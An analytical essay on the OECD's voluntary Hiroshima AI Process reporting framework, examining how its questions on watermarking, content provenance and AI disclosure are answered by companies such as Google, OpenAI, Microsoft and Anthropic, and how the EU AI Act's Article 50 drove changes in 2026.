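When the G7 published the Code of Conduct, it had no way to check whether anyone was following it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7's digital working group urged the OECD to develop one, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD began a pilot that July and launched the finished framework, a voluntary questionnaire about all eleven actions, on 7 February 2025. The OECD publishes organisations' answers online.

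### What the OECD asks

The 2025 version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has three questions about Action 7. Question 5a is about how users know "when they are interacting with an advanced AI system", which corresponds to the clause on labels. In question 5b, the OECD asks whether the organisation uses "content provenance detection, labeling or watermarking mechanisms" and, if so, how, and whether it follows international standards. Question 6b is about research on authentication and provenance. Organisations answered in their own words and at any length.

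A company could answer all three questions without revealing how well its marks work. The OECD did not ask for error rates or the share of output that carries a mark. It also did not ask whether the provenance data names the service or model, although Action 7 explicitly calls for this. Question 5b covers all media together, so a company whose main product generates text could answer it by describing an image watermark.

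The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* moves the same subjects to questions 26 and 27 and replaces much of the free text with tick-boxes. Question 26 covers how users learn that they are dealing with AI. Its options include a text notice, a persistent icon or sound, an "AI-generated" tag, and access to provenance information such as the model version. Companies can also tick a box for telling people when an AI system acts on their behalf, for example by making a purchase.

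Question 27 largely repeats the old 5b, with "yes", "no" and "not applicable" as the possible answers. Organisations that answer "yes" then get four follow-up questions:

- In 27.A they tick the methods they use: "latent disclosure" (hidden provenance information), "manifest disclosure" (a visible label), detection tools for hidden signals, or standards such as C2PA.
- In 27.B they say whether they use international standards or best practices.
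- In 27.C they say whether they "collaborate on or invest in research" on authentication and provenance.
- In 27.D they describe all this in their own words.

The boxes make it possible to count how many organisations report a practice, which was hard with essays. But they are coarse, since a company can tick the same boxes whether it marks everything or only its images. Because 27.C applies only after a "yes", it has no box for a developer that is researching watermarks but has not yet deployed one.

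Organisations do not have to report how well their mechanisms perform. In 27.D, they "may also indicate" whether the mechanisms are "tested for robustness against removal, tampering, or circumvention", so an organisation could write that it tests for all three and leave out the results. Each of the four follow-up questions also has a field for the tools and metrics organisations use, but the OECD does not ask for results there.

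### Who reports, and who checks

At the end of November 2026, the OECD's index listed 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Of the 2026 reports, 31 were listed with the date 2 October. Sixteen organisations had reports in both years, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Most of the growth came from organisations that do not build frontier models. France had no reports in 2025 and ten in 2026, including one from RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport. Fayston Preparatory School in Korea reported in both years. Reports like these may be useful to similar organisations, but the rising total is poor evidence that more developers of advanced AI are marking their output.

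Of those developers, Meta, Midjourney, DeepSeek and the company behind the chatbot Grok do not appear in either year. Amazon reported in 2025 and promised a new report under version 2.0, as did the French developer Mistral AI, but neither had one in the index by the end of November. More than 50 organisations made that promise at the launch in May, according to the OECD, and fewer than half had kept it. The others can still report, because the OECD accepts reports on a rolling basis.

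Of the missing reports, Meta's matters most for Action 7, because Indicator found weaknesses in both the company's marking and its labelling. A report would at least have put Meta's explanation on record. But the presence or absence of a report does not show whether a company complies with the Code of Conduct.

The OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before it publishes them, and it leaves responsibility for their accuracy with the organisations. By submitting the 2025 form, organisations confirmed that their answers were truthful to the best of their knowledge. Participating organisations can receive recognition under a Hiroshima AI Process brand, which the OECD says does not certify compliance with the Code of Conduct.

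### Four answers from 2025

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all reported in April 2025. Their answers to 5a and 5b compare with the clauses of Action 7 as follows:

| Company | Marks on content | Tools for checking content | Telling users they are dealing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID in images, audio, video and text | "About this image" shows whether an image carries SynthID | FAQs, introductory screens and disclaimers |
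| OpenAI | Content Credentials on images and Sora videos, a watermark in Voice Engine audio, and a visible mark on Sora videos | None described | Developers who build on OpenAI's models must disclose the AI unless it is obvious |
| Microsoft | Content Credentials on output from DALL·E models, and a watermark in DALL·E images from its Azure service | "Specialized tools" can find the watermark; no public checker described | Notices inside Copilot |
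| Anthropic | Refers readers to its website | Refers readers to its website | Reminders at sign-up and in conversations, and disclaimers in its terms |

Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) was the broadest of the four. It was the only one to describe a watermark for text, and it acknowledged that the techniques were "still nascent and case-specific". On C2PA, Google wrote that it had a seat on the steering committee and that Search, Ads and YouTube were implementing the standard. It did not say that images from its own generators carried credentials, as images from Gemini now do. The report also did little to show whether Google's provenance data named the service or model.

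OpenAI came closer on that clause because it described credentials that record how and when its platform created or modified a file. It did not mention a text watermark. Its audio watermark covered only one product, Voice Engine, and OpenAI called the signals "hard to remove" without citing a test. For its research on provenance, it referred back to the same answer, where the relevant items are its work with C2PA and on a NIST task force on synthetic content.

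Microsoft devoted most of its answer to the 2024 elections. It described a pilot in which campaigns, election authorities and news organisations could add credentials to their own authentic material, which is useful but falls outside Action 7. Its most technical claim was that the watermark in its DALL·E images would survive "common modifications such as resizing or cropping" and could help recover a removed credential. Microsoft gave no figures, and its own researchers later put little confidence in credentials recovered for cropped images.

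Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers question 5b in one sentence, referring the reader to the "Transparency of AI Generation" section of the company's Transparency Hub. Most of the other answers, including the one to 6b, do the same. This means Anthropic has only one account of its practices to keep up to date. But the company can rewrite its website at any time, so the report preserves no record of what it did about provenance in April 2025. The hub's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists the Code of Conduct among the commitments related to Anthropic's work on risk.

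None of the four gave a detection rate, a false-positive rate or the share of its output that carried a mark. Google's omission was a choice, since Dathathri and colleagues had published detection results for SynthID-Text the year before.

### How far to believe the answers

Outside tests provide evidence on a few of these claims. OpenAI reported that it added credentials to Sora videos, but copies saved with a right-click lacked them. Google reported that YouTube was implementing C2PA, but YouTube removed the credential from the Washington Post's test video and labelled only about half the AI content in Indicator's second audit. Neither statement was false, but both left out how often the mark is present and visible, which matters most to someone trying to identify a video.

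Reporting is also voluntary, and organisations that choose to describe their provenance work probably do more of it than those that don't. Even an accurate summary of the reports would therefore overstate what the industry as a whole does. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) analyses 20 of the first reports. Its main finding on marking is that watermarks, cryptographic signatures and Content Credentials "remain limited beyond some large firms", as the OECD (2025) put it when the study came out. If technical marking was rare even among the smaller volunteers, it was probably rarer still among small developers in general.

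Some of this may have an innocent explanation, since a firm that sells software for sorting invoices, for example, has little reason to watermark anything. Version 2.0 lets such a firm tick "not applicable". In the 2025 essays, it was harder to tell firms that didn't need marks from firms that had neglected them.

### Comparing and ranking reports

Because companies could answer at any length, their reports vary widely in length. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, lists 10 pages for the Japanese AI company ABEJA, 18 for Hitachi and 23 for Amazon. Google's report (Google, 2025) is 28 pages long.

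Bogen and colleagues found that writing the reports had both internal and external value for the companies. They also found that the flexible format helped a wide range of organisations take part, but made the reports hard to compare and left their purpose and intended audience unclear. The lack of a clear audience is evident in the answers on Action 7. Microsoft's long account of its election work, for example, seems to have been written neither for a fact-checker, who would want to know where to submit a suspicious file, nor for a regulator, who would want error rates.

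In the OECD post *Inside AI risk management*, published in November 2026, Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo say that the tick-boxes in version 2.0 let readers see how many organisations report a practice as well as how each one carries it out. The post is the first in a series on the 31 reports submitted between June and September. A fuller analysis will follow, and the OECD has extended the deadline for inclusion in it from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027.

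Participants want different things from the framework. Salesforce, a business software company that reported in both years, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that common reporting can reduce fragmentation in AI governance and help companies compete. According to IT Brief Australia, Microsoft, which helped develop version 2.0, considers the lack of consistent measurement a major gap and says nobody can properly assess progress if every organisation measures differently.

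There are good reasons not to rank the companies, even if their answers were comparable. A ranking would put a school and a transport operator on the same scale as Google. It would also reward confident claims, because the OECD does not check any of them. A company that admitted its text watermark failed after paraphrasing would rank below one that had never tested its watermark. Small organisations could avoid a poor score by not reporting, and the framework would lose the broad participation that Bogen and colleagues count among its strengths.

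These objections are much weaker against a narrow comparison. Companies that offer image generators could all report what share of downloaded files carry a valid credential, and outsiders could check the figure by downloading some files themselves. Version 2.0 lets a company volunteer this figure in 27.D, but no question requires it.

### What changed in 2026, and why

By the time the four companies reported again, their answers from 2025 were badly out of date. Tarre reported that Google had marked 60,000 years of audio with SynthID. OpenAI, which had previously watermarked one audio product, was using SynthID in images and supported audio and had a public checker. On 31 July 2026, it announced API access to the checker so that other organisations could build it into their own software. This is one of the few cases where a developer has supplied almost exactly what Action 7 describes, a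 tool or API for identifying its own output. Anthropic, which had offered a link in its 2025 answer, now attaches credentials to files and watermarks Claude's text.

The most likely cause is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Systems that only assist with standard editing, or that do not substantially alter the user's input, are exempt. Article 50 also requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it.

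Much of this resembles Action 7, including the allowance for feasibility. The main difference is that Article 50 is law. It has applied since August 2026 to all providers that offer AI products in Europe, with penalties for noncompliance, as heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* explained beforehand. It also covers systems other than the most advanced ones and requires interoperability, which the G7 only encouraged, in a different action.

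The EU Code of Practice sets out specific methods for meeting these general requirements, mainly signed metadata and watermarks. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but they have to meet Article 50 either way. Google signed on 24 July 2026, according to Massin. Cohere (2026), a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, signed a week later and said that signing supported its compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI's extension to audio came the same day, two days before the Article 50 duty took effect.

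The text watermarks are stronger evidence than timing alone that companies were responding mainly to the AI Act rather than the Code of Conduct, though they don't settle the question. Anthropic and OpenAI both attribute their text watermarks to the Act, and OpenAI planned to turn its watermark on by default only in the EU. The Code had covered text since 2023, with no geographical limits. If the Code had been OpenAI's main reason, the company would have had no reason to treat users in Japan, where the Hiroshima process began, differently from users in France.

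The evidence on images is less clear. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026, almost three months before the law applied, and OpenAI's credentials date from 2024. Google was watermarking Gemini's text before its 2025 report. The companies may have taken these steps to prepare early for the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, or for other reasons, such as fear of deepfakes in elections.

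Another plausible argument is that the law depended on earlier voluntary work. Legislators can require marks that reflect the state of the art only if someone has already developed the technology, and companies could not have met the August deadline without C2PA and SynthID. Massin presents Google's signature as a continuation of its work on both. But C2PA dates from 2021 and SynthID from August 2023, so both predate the Code of Conduct. In its 2025 report, Microsoft linked its provenance work to C2PA and to an agreement on election deepfakes that it signed with 26 other technology companies in February 2024. OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee in 2024, after the G7 called for work on common standards. In its report to the OECD, OpenAI explained its role there as a way to build trust in online media and did not credit the Code of Conduct.

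Since then, the law may have become a reason to report. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared version 2.0 with the AI Act and a separate EU code for general-purpose models. It found that 80% of the questions touch on EU requirements, and that 58% of those (about 46% of the whole questionnaire) align strongly or partly. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, Ségerie and Salter call this good news for companies, which can reuse evidence prepared for the EU when they report on the Code of Conduct.
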